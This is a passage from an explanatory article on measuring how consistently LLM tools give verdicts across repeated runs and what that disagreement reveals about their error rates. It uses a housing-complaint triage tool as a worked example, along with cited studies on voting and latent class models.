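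Semantic entropy applies the formula to groups of texts with the same meaning instead of fixed verdicts. Unlike the other measures, it can show whether the notes agree on anything beyond the verdict. All five notes on the gas letter recommend an inspection, so every measure so far gives a perfect result. But suppose two notes recommend inspecting the boiler, two the cooker and one the meter. The groups contain 40%, 40% and 20% of the notes, and the semantic entropy is 1.52 bits. If the grouping software put "the boiler" and "the combi unit" in separate groups, there would be four groups and the semantic entropy would rise to 1.92 bits.

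### A few cases near a coin flip

Two very different tools could both have a disagreement rate of 8.4% over 400 letters. The first departs from its usual verdict 4.4% of the time on every letter. The second always gives the same verdict on 333 letters and gives each verdict half the time on the other 67. If both have the same flag rate, they also have the same kappa. Their unanimous shares are close too, since over five runs the first tool would give the same verdict every time on about 320 letters and the second on about 337.

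The tools differ in how many letters would split three to two, about seven for the first and about 42 for the second. This matters if the council plans to take majority votes. Two separate majorities of five would differ on fewer than one of the 400 letters for the first tool, but on about 34 for the second, because the majority of five coin flips is as random as a single flip. An audit should therefore report how many letters split five to none, four to one and three to two, as well as the average.

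Yagubyan's judges were closer to the second kind. Two small, now old OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared a pair of answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions (28%) and never changed its verdict on another eight or ten, depending on the judge. On one question the flip rate reached 56%, which means the most common verdict won fewer than half of the runs. This was possible only because the judges could also call a tie.

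Yagubyan takes the mean of 13.6% to imply that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun. This is an underestimate, because 13.6% is the share of runs outside the majority, and either of the two runs being compared could be the one outside it. If ties were rare, two runs would disagree between 14% and 24% of the time. However, Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first, so some of the flips may reflect the order of the answers rather than chance.

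The study also measured how many runs a majority vote needs to match the majority of all 50. One run matched it 87% of the time, three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and 11 runs reached 95%. Those are averages over questions that behave very differently, so 11 is a poor guide for any particular case. Three runs were enough for 95% on the 14 steadiest questions, but reaching even 90% on the other 15 questions took 15 runs. The mould letter would need about 45 runs for the majority to be "inspect" 95% of the time, while a letter on which the tool departs from its usual verdict once in ten runs would need only three.

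### Stable totals and unstable cases

Wavering verdicts can still add up to a steady total. In Ayyagari's first pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared answers from two smaller Gemini models to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. It wavered on ten of the prompts, or 20%, and on those ten, 32% of the pairs of runs differed. Multiplying the two gives the overall disagreement rate:

20% × 32% = 6.4%

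Yet the same model won overall in all ten runs. The housing tool would behave similarly. About 34 letters change verdict from one run to the next, but the changes largely cancel out, and the number of flagged letters typically differs from its average of 120 by only about four. A manager deciding how many inspectors to hire can rely on the total from a single run, but for the tenants who wrote those 34 letters, the verdict depends on which run is used.

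Larger tests don't always produce a stable ranking. When Ayyagari extended the study to ten competing models, Gemini 2.5 Pro still put the same models in its top three and top five every time. Two less consistent judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, put different models in their top three or top five in about half of the pairs of runs. Totals are reliable when the gaps between them are large compared with the noise, which an auditor can check by computing the total separately for each run.

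Splitting the rate in two, as Ayyagari does, also makes judges easier to compare. In a second pilot with 80 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on about 21% of the items and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 7.5%. On those items, Haiku was no more consistent than Gemini, with inconsistency rates of about 38% and 33% respectively.

The choice of cases can raise all of these figures. Yagubyan deliberately paired good answers with other good answers and calls the result a stress test. Ayyagari's pilots compared a stronger model with a weaker one, which should make more of the choices easy. If the tool with 67 coin-flip letters were tested on a set in which half the letters were coin-flips, its disagreement rate would be 25% instead of 8.4%, even though the tool had not changed. Oversampling borderline letters is a sensible way to study them, provided that the auditor then weights each group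 by its share of the council's post. Here, giving the coin-flip letters (50% disagreement) a weight of 17% and the rest (no disagreement) a weight of 83% brings the rate back to 8.4%.

### Getting it right every time

Sometimes a single slip is enough to do the damage. Suppose the tool rereads every waiting letter each morning, and one "no inspection" verdict takes the letter off the inspectors' list. A hazard that waits three days stays on the list only if the tool gets it right three times running. To estimate the chance of that for a letter with c right verdicts in n runs, the auditor counts the sets of k runs that contain no error:

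probability that all k runs are right = (ways to choose k of the c right runs) ÷ (ways to choose k of all n runs)

Unlike the others, this measure needs reference answers. The mould letter has three right verdicts out of five. Of the ten ways to choose three runs, only one avoids both errors, so the estimate is 10%. It is 40% for the tap letter, 100% for the gas and gate letters, and zero for the socket letter, which gives an average of 50%. Cubing the single-run accuracy of 68% would have given 31%, which is too low because it assumes that errors are spread randomly across the letters, but five of the eight are on the socket letter. The estimate for any one letter is rough. For the mould letter, the true figure is 0.62³, or 24%, compared with the estimate of 10%.

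In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used this measure to test 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each model all 544 questions six times. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Besides scoring each question, they estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on four runs of each variant, which requires 16 right answers out of 16.

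| Model | One run right | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The gap between "at least one" and "all four" is the share of questions on which four runs would give a mixture of right and wrong answers. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it is 31%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test, it is 0.4%, and Astra would get about 2% of questions wrong all four times. Astra's errors are therefore almost all on questions it would get wrong every time. If the errors had been spread randomly across questions and runs, it would have answered about 91% of questions correctly all four times.

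The family score measures more than repeatability, because much of the drop comes from adding questions rather than runs. A model that gets 97.5% of questions right on all four runs would get four unrelated questions right about 90% of the time, close to Astra's 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the average shortfall across the 18 models to questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half to answers that varied. An auditor who wants to measure variation alone should use the single-question columns.

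The way the questions were selected also makes the models look worse than they would on a random set of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of leading models had failed it at least once. People also made some mistakes on the questions. A family of questions was kept only if at least three of four people solved its first question, and their accuracy on the ones kept was 91%. Someone that accurate on each question independently would get all four variants right only 68% of the time, with one attempt at each.

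Scores that require a long string of right answers also magnify small grading mistakes. A model graded the responses, and a check by a second model suggested that about 0.3% of all responses were marked wrong but might have been acceptable. If a grader randomly marked 0.3% of right answers wrong, a model that was always right would score only 95% on the 16-out-of-16 measure. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. The questions without pictures are the closer comparison for a tool that reads letters, and the top nine models had family scores between 83% and 97% on those questions.

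### Asking again on another day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff then annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. One of the five criteria was consistency, which Full Fact defines as giving materially the same answer over time and across different ways of asking the question.

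Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one where a model failed to produce a coherent answer. More often, the models presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

Daily questioning mixes all the causes of variation, but the order of the answers helps to separate them. If the answers alternate from day to day, the random draws are the most likely cause. If the answer changes on day 30 and stays changed until day 70, that suggests an update or a new source. The housing auditor could make the same check by comparing pairs of runs from the same afternoon with pairs run four weeks apart. If the same-afternoon pairs disagreed 8.4% of the time and the four-week pairs 12%, and the gap was too large to be chance, then something other than the random draws had changed.

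A chatbot can also be right to change its answer. In an earlier analysis, published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them. Several models gave misinformation both times. A chatbot that repeated a false claim before the article appeared and corrected it afterwards would have scored worse for consistency than one that repeated it both times.

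## What disagreement reveals about error and what it hides

When someone reruns the housing tool, 8.4% of letters get a different verdict. At least 4.2% of the tool's verdicts must therefore be wrong, which we can conclude without an expert reading any letters. The tool could still be wrong most of the time.

### The smallest error rate that fits

Assume that each letter has one right verdict. If two runs on a letter give different verdicts, at least one of them must be wrong. The chance that at least one of two runs is wrong can't be more than the two runs' chances of being wrong added together, so

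disagreement rate ≤ 2 × error rate

and the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. This holds for each letter, so it also holds for the average, and it works for any number of categories.

With only two categories, the auditor can infer slightly more. If the tool gets a letter wrong with probability e, two independent runs differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Runs on the mould letter differ 47% of the time, so the tool must be wrong on either 38% or 62% of them, and comparing runs can't show which. Runs on the warm-socket letter never differ, so the tool is either always right or always wrong about it.

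For a whole set of letters, let E be the average of e and d the disagreement rate. Averaging 2e(1 − e) over the letters gives

d = 2E(1 − E) − 2 × (variance of e between letters)

A variance can't be negative, so d is at most 2E(1 − E). Solving for E gives a lower and an upper limit:

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) ÷ 2 ≤ E ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d)) ÷ 2

A disagreement rate of 8.4% is therefore compatible with any error rate from 4.4% to 95.6%. The upper limit mirrors the lower one because the calculation doesn't use the reference answers. If the experts reversed every reference answer, the runs would disagree just as often, but every right verdict would become wrong. An auditor who assumes the tool is right more often than not can lower the upper limit to 50%, but the range is still too wide to help a council decide whether to use the tool.

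The tool's actual error rate is 13%. With two categories, it splits exactly into two parts:

error rate = half the disagreement rate + the chance that two runs are both wrong

Disagreement accounts for 4.2 percentage points of the 13% error here, or about a third. Chen and Li (2026) used a similar identity in *Probability Contracts*, for probabilities instead of verdicts. They asked four model set-ups for the probability of the same event in two different ways, in 1,000 small invented worlds where they could calculate the right answer. Half the gap between the two replies accounted for 11% to 52% of the average error, depending on the set-up.

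The lower limit on the error rate also depends on how well the auditor has measured disagreement. The 95% interval for the housing tool's disagreement rate starts at 6.5%, which would put the limit at 3.4%. Coding mistakes can inflate the limit. If a coder randomly miscoded 3% of the notes, even a perfect tool would appear to have an error rate of at least 3%. If experts can reasonably disagree about a letter, two different verdicts on it don't prove that either is wrong.

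### A test on computer programs

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, proved the first of these bounds for programs written by language models. If two programs written for the same task return different results for the same input, at least one has a fault. They tested the idea with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164 tasks). Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers ran pairs of these on 1,000 generated inputs, then checked the programs against known correct solutions.

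A model's programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where they made errors, and on 66% of such tasks in HumanEval. As the proof guarantees, they never disagreed on a task without errors. Ranking the models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many showed errors, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

For a method that needs no correct answers, this one is good at identifying which tasks contain errors and which models make more of them, but it is much less useful for estimating how large the error is. On MBPP, the average error was 30% and the average disagreement was 12%, so the bound guaranteed only that the error was at least 6%. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was still 19%.

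The method also worked less well on some of the better models. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest average error on HumanEval, at 6.1%. Its programs disagreed on only 28% of the tasks where they made errors, and where they agreed, the average error was still 5.3%. The programs from Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, disagreed on 92% of the tasks where they made errors, and the average error fell from 21% overall to 2.6% where they agreed. All of these models are now old, but the contrast is a reason not to trust agreement more just because a model is better.

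Sampling more programs per task exposed more of the faulty tasks, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 also increased detection, from 54% to 81%. A housing auditor could raise the temperature too, but would then be testing the tool at a different setting from the one the council uses.

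Disagreement reveals errors more easily in programs than in written notes. A computer can compare two programs' outputs exactly, without a coder to classify them. Programs can also be run on many inputs, so two faulty programs that agree on 990 may still differ on another ten, whereas a note gives only one verdict on one letter. And faulty programs can return different wrong results for the same input, but if a tool has only two possible verdicts, two runs that are both wrong about a letter always agree.

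### Errors that every run repeats

In the housing audit, all five runs agreed on 336 of the 400 letters (84%), split four to one on 24, and split three to two on 40. Comparing these verdicts with the reference answers shows where the errors are.

| How the five runs split | Letters | Letters with a wrong majority | Wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 336 | 26 (8%) | 130 of 1,680 (8%) |
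| Four to one | 24 | 4 (17%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Three to two | 40 | 14 (35%) | 94 of 200 (47%) |
| All letters | 400 | 44 (11%) | 260 of 2,000 (13%) |

Without the reference answers, the auditor would have only the first two columns, but could still tell that at least 104 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong. This is because, whichever verdict is right, each letter that split four to one has at least one wrong verdict and each that split three to two has at least two. The actual number is 260, and half of those are on the 26 letters that the tool got wrong in every run. Ten of the 26 describe real hazards, including the warm socket.

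In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in Qwen and Llama models. They counted a wrong answer at temperature zero as a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all had the same meaning. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found an extreme case in GPT-6.2 Astra, which made few errors on easy questions but would repeat nearly all of them.

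Tan and colleagues also tested methods of detecting errors. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost entirely from the definition, since entropy measures disagreement and all samples agree on a self-consistent error. The more informative result is that methods that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors, including asking the model whether its answer was true and training a classifier on the model's internal activity.

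Reasoning before answering may make the remaining errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used five sets of questions to test two sizes of Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched, typically by 13 percentage points, which made the remaining errors harder to find by sampling again. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

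A second model can expose some consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a four-option science question, they chose the same wrong option 71% of the time, compared with 38% expected by chance. There were only 14 such questions.

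### What a majority vote can correct

A single run of the housing tool gets 52 of the 400 letters wrong on average (13%). Taking the majority of five runs lowers this to 44 (11%). All of the improvement comes from the 64 split letters. Voting removes the occasional wrong verdict on the 46 where the majority is right, but it also removes the occasional right verdict on the other 18.

Voting mainly reduces false alarms. A single run sends inspectors to an average of 36 homes that don't need a visit, and voting reduces this to 29. But the number of missed hazards falls only from 16 to 15 out of 100, because the tool misses ten on every run. Even if someone resolved every split letter correctly, the tool would still miss 10% of hazards, five times the council's limit of 2%.

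More runs can't solve this. With unlimited runs, the majority verdict on each letter would be the one the tool is more likely to give. If the tool is wrong about a letter 60% of the time, the majority verdict from 51 runs is wrong 93% of the time. Some of the 26 consistently wrong letters might split in a longer series, but if the tool is usually wrong about them, the majority would still be wrong.

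*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised the overall accuracy of a small Qwen model from 34% to 37% and that of a small Llama model from 27% to 31%, because a few large gains outweighed many losses. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama. If the same people keep sending in the kind of case that the tool usually gets wrong, voting would make their results worse while the average improved.

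Voting helps even less when a model rarely changes its answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) asked eight models 1,037 questions from past American law-school admission tests, five times each. The six larger models each gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. The two small models did so on only 35% and 45% of the questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 and 4.9 points.

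A gain of 1.7 points can be large for a model that makes few errors. For GPT-5, it meant the error rate fell from 2.7% to 1.0%, which seems to contradict Ku's conclusion that voting does little to correct such models' errors. But Ku compared each vote with the first of the five runs, and GPT-5's first run was unusually poor. In separate single runs on the same questions, it was wrong only 1.2% to 1.4% of the time, so most of the apparent gain came from the choice of baseline. An auditor should compare the vote with the average of all the runs.

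*When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) found that majority voting could correct almost nothing on a routine labelling task, because five runs at a temperature of 0.7 gave identical answers on 99% of 200 pairs of items. Voting cost five times as much as a single run at temperature zero and raised the F1 score from 0.969 to 0.974.

Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tried seven weighted voting methods on eight model configurations and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority 98.5% of the time.

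### Requiring four runs out of five

Instead of accepting every majority, the council could act only when at least four runs agree and have an officer read the other letters.

| Verdict accepted when | Letters decided by the tool | Wrong among these | Letters for an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five agree | 400 | 44 (11.0%) | 0 |
| Four of five agree | 360 | 30 (8.3%) | 40 |
| All five agree | 336 | 26 (7.7%) | 64 |

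The four-of-five rule is a good way to use an officer's time. An officer who read the 40 letters that split three to two would find 14 wrong majorities, compared with about three in 40 randomly chosen unanimous letters. Requiring all five runs to agree would add 24 letters to the officer's pile and expose only four more wrong majorities. Under either rule, some accepted verdicts could still be wrong. Even if the officer decided all 40 three-to-two letters correctly, the council would still miss 11 of the 100 hazards.

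In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues checked the reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test in which models calculate medical scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had helped to produce those answers. They had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer without seeing the original, and accepted a new answer if at least four copies agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This gave them answers to 887 of the 1,047 questions (85%), and they set the rest aside as unresolved.

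Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the new and original answers differed most. The new answers matched the physicians' on 37 and the original answers on 10. The procedure greatly improved the reference answers, but on 13 of the 50 questions (26%) the copies had agreed on an answer that differed from the physician's. That rate doesn't apply to all 887 questions, because Ye and colleagues picked the most disputed ones. Also, only one physician worked on each question. Ye and colleagues warn that the five copies shared a model and a prompt, so voting would not catch a scoring rule that all of them misread in the same way.

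*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used a model to label distorted patterns of thinking in text. It kept labels that appeared in at least four of five runs and marked cases with no such label as ambiguous. The paper treats this threshold as a sign of the model's certainty, which is reasonable as long as certainty isn't taken to mean that the labels are accurate.

### How well consistency predicts correctness

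In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement between runs helped predict errors. They gave 130 prompts to two OpenAI and two Claude models, five times each, and used the entropy of the answers to predict which majority answers were wrong. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Right answers were mostly unanimous, while wrong ones often came with some disagreement. Using splits between the housing tool's runs to predict its errors would give an AUROC of 0.65, near the bottom of this range.

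The results varied by task, from 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on school mathematics to 0.96 on instructions such as writing a sentence without any digits. For the instruction prompts, the program recorded only whether each output followed the instruction, so the entropy already contained information about which outputs were right. The figures for mathematics and multiple choice are therefore a better guide for an auditor who has no correct answers.

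Ding's results are less favourable. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models to hard science and mathematics questions, in batches of 50 per question. Agreement among the 50 answers only weakly predicted whether the majority was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Ding later ran a smaller check on Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 science questions. The table shows how often the majority was wrong on the science questions, overall and where at least 80% of the answers agreed.

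| Model | Majority wrong, all questions | Majority wrong, at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |

For GPT-4.1, agreement among answers was almost useless for predicting whether they were correct. The model reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, more often than the mini model, but was no more accurate. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate was nearly 50% lower when agreement was strong. An auditor therefore needs the overall error rate to interpret the error rate among consistent answers. Some of the science questions may also have had wrong reference answers, which would make the models look more confidently wrong than they were.

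These studies probably differ largely because the errors had different causes. If a model can usually solve a problem but sometimes slips, its errors will differ from run to run, so agreement suggests that the answer is right. If it has learned something wrong, it will tend to repeat the mistake. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a related pattern in medicine: models that applied a concept more consistently across related questions were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for the models' scores on standard tests.

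The housing tool's verdicts vary from run to run on mould but not on warm sockets, so an auditor who reads only the letters with split verdicts will learn a lot about its errors on mould but miss any errors on sockets. Statistical models such as the one in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) are meant to estimate the errors that disagreement doesn't reveal as well, but they need assumptions that the repeated verdicts alone cannot confirm.

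## Estimating error rates when no correct answers are available

The repeated verdicts show only that the housing tool's error rate is at least 4.4%, while the true figure is 13%. Latent class models are meant to estimate the errors that don't show up as disagreement between runs. They treat the right verdict on each letter as unobserved and look for the error rates that best explain how often the runs agree. This requires an assumption about how the tool makes mistakes. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be precise but far too low.

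### Why two runs are too few

The auditor has three unknowns: the prevalence h (the share of letters that describe a hazard), the sensitivity s, and the false-alarm rate f. The simplest latent class model assumes that each run flags every letter that describes a hazard with probability s and every harmless letter with probability f, and that runs are independent given the truth about the letter.

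With two runs per letter, the model gives these frequencies:

both runs flag the letter = h s² + (1 − h) f²

exactly one run flags it = 2h s(1 − s) + 2(1 − h) f(1 − f)

Both runs of the housing tool flag 25.8% of the letters, and exactly one run flags another 8.4%. The share that neither run flags adds no information, because the three shares must sum to 100%. That leaves two equations for three unknowns (the share of letters that describe a hazard, the miss rate, and the false-alarm rate), so many answers fit. For example, 35% of the letters might describe a hazard, with each run missing 14% of those and never raising a false alarm. Or 26% might describe a hazard, with each run catching every one but also flagging 6% of the harmless letters.

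A third run adds a third free frequency, which can be enough. Let m₁ be the chance that one run flags a letter, m₂ the chance that two runs both do, and m₃ the chance that three runs all do. For the housing tool these are 0.300, 0.258 and 0.241. The values of s and f are then the two solutions of

x² − ax + b = 0, where a = (m₃ − m₁m₂) ÷ (m₂ − m₁²) and b = am₁ − m₂

The solutions are 0.94 and 0.04, and the prevalence is (m₁ − f) ÷ (s − f), or 29%.

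The auditor can't tell from the equation which solution is correct. The runs would look the same if 71% of the letters described hazards and the tool flagged 4% of those and 94% of the harmless ones. To rule this out, the auditor has to assume that the tool flags letters describing hazards at a higher rate than harmless ones. The difference between the two rates, called the acceptance gap or Youden's J, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and must be above zero.

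The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the general method in 1979 for cases such as several doctors recording the same facts about a patient, sometimes wrongly. It allows each observer to have different error rates. Three observers who each give a yes-or-no verdict can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns sum to one, so seven are free, as many as there are unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each observer.

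In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough to estimate error rates if there are two populations with different prevalences. The auditor might put letters from old tower blocks and letters from new houses through both the tool and a second model. Each group gives three free frequencies, which makes six in total for six unknowns, the two prevalences and two error rates for each model. This assumes that the models err independently and that each has the same error rates in both groups. The second assumption fails if old blocks have more wiring faults and the tool is bad at wiring. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that when a model judges the work of AI agents, its error rates can depend on the records it reads, so auditors can't in general apply the rates measured on one agent to another.

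### What the model makes of a repeated mistake

The estimates for the housing tool are badly wrong:

| | Letters with a hazard | Hazards missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 25% | 16% | 12% | 13% |
| Model fitted to three runs | 29% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Model fitted to five runs | 29% | 7% | 5% | 5% |

The cause is visible in the number of "inspect" verdicts that each letter received:

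| "Inspect" verdicts out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with a hazard | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 76 |
| Letters without one | 234 | 16 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| All letters | 244 | 17 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 92 |

If runs were independent, a tool that misses 16% of hazards would miss the same hazard in all five runs about once in 10,000 times. The housing tool did so on 10 of 100 letters, including the one about the warm socket. A statistical model that assumes independence classifies those ten letters as harmless, because under that assumption the best explanation for five "no inspection" verdicts is that there was no hazard. It also classifies the 16 unanimous false alarms as real hazards. The errors it still counts are mostly those where the runs disagreed.

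With five runs, an auditor could notice that something is wrong without any reference answers. There are five free frequencies for three unknowns, so the statistical model can fail to fit the data. The fitted model predicts that about 85 letters will split four to one and about 10 will split three to two, but the actual numbers are 24 and 40. With three runs, the model fits perfectly, so the auditor would see no mismatch. Even with five runs, the auditor can't work out the error rates just from knowing that the runs are not independent.

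### What ten runs are worth

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Yichi Zhang and Ignacio Martinez of Google measured how badly the assumption fails. They collected 52,500 judgements from seven open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model had to decide whether a response to a question agreed with a known answer, which is difficult because the same answer can take several algebraic forms. Zhang and Martinez checked these decisions against human labels from at least two annotators, with a third to settle disputes.

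The 250 responses came from a balanced set of 150, of which about half were correct, and a hard set of 100, of which about a quarter were correct. Every model judged each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7 under each of three prompts. The first was the benchmark's own prompt, the second also asked for a difficulty rating, and the third withheld the known answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself. Seven models, three prompts and two sets make 42 settings.

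Among responses with the same human label, the correlation between runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the balanced set. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (runs − 1) × correlation, gives the effective number of independent runs, which was between 1.07 and 1.81 for ten runs. More runs would have added little, because the effective number approaches 1 ÷ correlation as the number of runs grows, and this limit was never above 2 on the balanced set or above 3.13 in any setting. Runs of larger models were no less correlated than runs of smaller ones, and the models' own difficulty ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variance.

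Zhang and Martinez then fitted the standard latent class model and compared its estimates with the human labels. Its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate, the equivalent of the housing tool's false alarms, did not contain the true value in any of the 42 settings. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42, with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. Averaging more runs would not correct this underestimate. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the shortfall was about 22 points with either three runs or twenty.

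Zhang and Martinez tested small models on one kind of task at one temperature, and they don't claim that the same correlations hold elsewhere. But Tan and colleagues found consistent errors in Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to this benchmark.

### The correlation that matters for errors

The housing tool's intraclass correlation of 0.80 for flags overstates how strongly its errors repeat, because much of the correlation comes from the tool correctly distinguishing hazards from harmless letters. A tool that was always right would have an overall correlation of 1 and no errors to repeat. To measure how strongly errors repeat, the auditor has to calculate the correlation separately for letters that report hazards and for harmless letters.

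The tool's acceptance gap is 0.84 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.72. The part of the between-case variance that reflects real differences between hazards and other letters is

prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × gap² = 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.72² ≈ 0.097

The total between-case variance was 0.168, so the remaining 0.071 is variation among letters of the same kind. The within-case variance was 0.042, which gives

within-class correlation = 0.071 ÷ (0.071 + 0.042) ≈ 0.63

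This matches the correlation of the tool's errors, because its two error rates are close together. For estimating error rates, five runs give as much information as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.63), or about 1.4, independent runs, and an unlimited number would give as much as about 1.6. The auditor needs reference answers to calculate the error correlation directly. Without them, the auditor has to use a statistical model to estimate it from the verdicts, together with the model's other unknowns.

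### Adding the correlation to the model

Zhang and Martinez propose a model that does this. It gives each letter its own chance of being flagged, whereas the standard model gives every hazard the same chance. The chances are drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, with an average of s for hazards and f for harmless letters. One extra parameter, the within-class correlation, sets how widely the chances spread around those averages. At a correlation of zero, this beta-binomial model is the same as the standard one. At 0.9, most hazards are flagged nearly always or nearly never, so a letter like the one about the socket no longer looks impossible.

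There are now four unknowns: the prevalence, the two error rates and the correlation. Four runs give four free frequencies, but the equations can have two valid solutions. In an example from Zhang and Martinez, half the items are positive, the false-acceptance rate is 15%, the false-rejection rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.5. A model with a prevalence of 25%, error rates of 38% and 5% and a correlation of 0.71 gives exactly the same frequencies over four runs. The frequencies differ only when a fifth run is added, and Zhang and Martinez prove that five runs are enough to determine the unknowns for almost all values. If the correlation is 1, no number of runs is enough, because every run gives the same verdict on a given item.

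On the balanced set, the new model's 95% intervals contained the true prevalence in 19 of 21 settings (90%) and the true false-acceptance rate in the same number. All 21 settings used the same 150 responses, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be. The intervals were also very wide, averaging 53 percentage points for false acceptance (for example, from 5% to 58%). That width accurately reflected how little information the runs provided, but a council could not set a policy using intervals this imprecise.

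Accuracy depended heavily on the acceptance gap. The table shows how far, on average, the model's estimates were from the human labels. AUROC here measures how well the model ranks correct responses above incorrect ones.

| Acceptance gap | Settings | AUROC | Error in prevalence | Error in the sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 | 34 points | 62 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 12 points | 16 points |
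| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 | 5 points | 11 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 3 points | 10 points |

In seven settings, all on the hard set with the known answer withheld, the gap was zero or negative, so the judge accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones. Because the model assumes a positive gap, it could fit only a solution with right and wrong responses swapped, and its intervals missed both error rates in all seven settings. This failure can't be detected from the verdicts alone. Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating the gap from a few labelled cases before trusting any fit of this kind.

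The housing tool is in the third row, with a gap of 0.72. Its two error rates add up to 28 points, so an average error of 11 points would put the estimate at 17 or 39.

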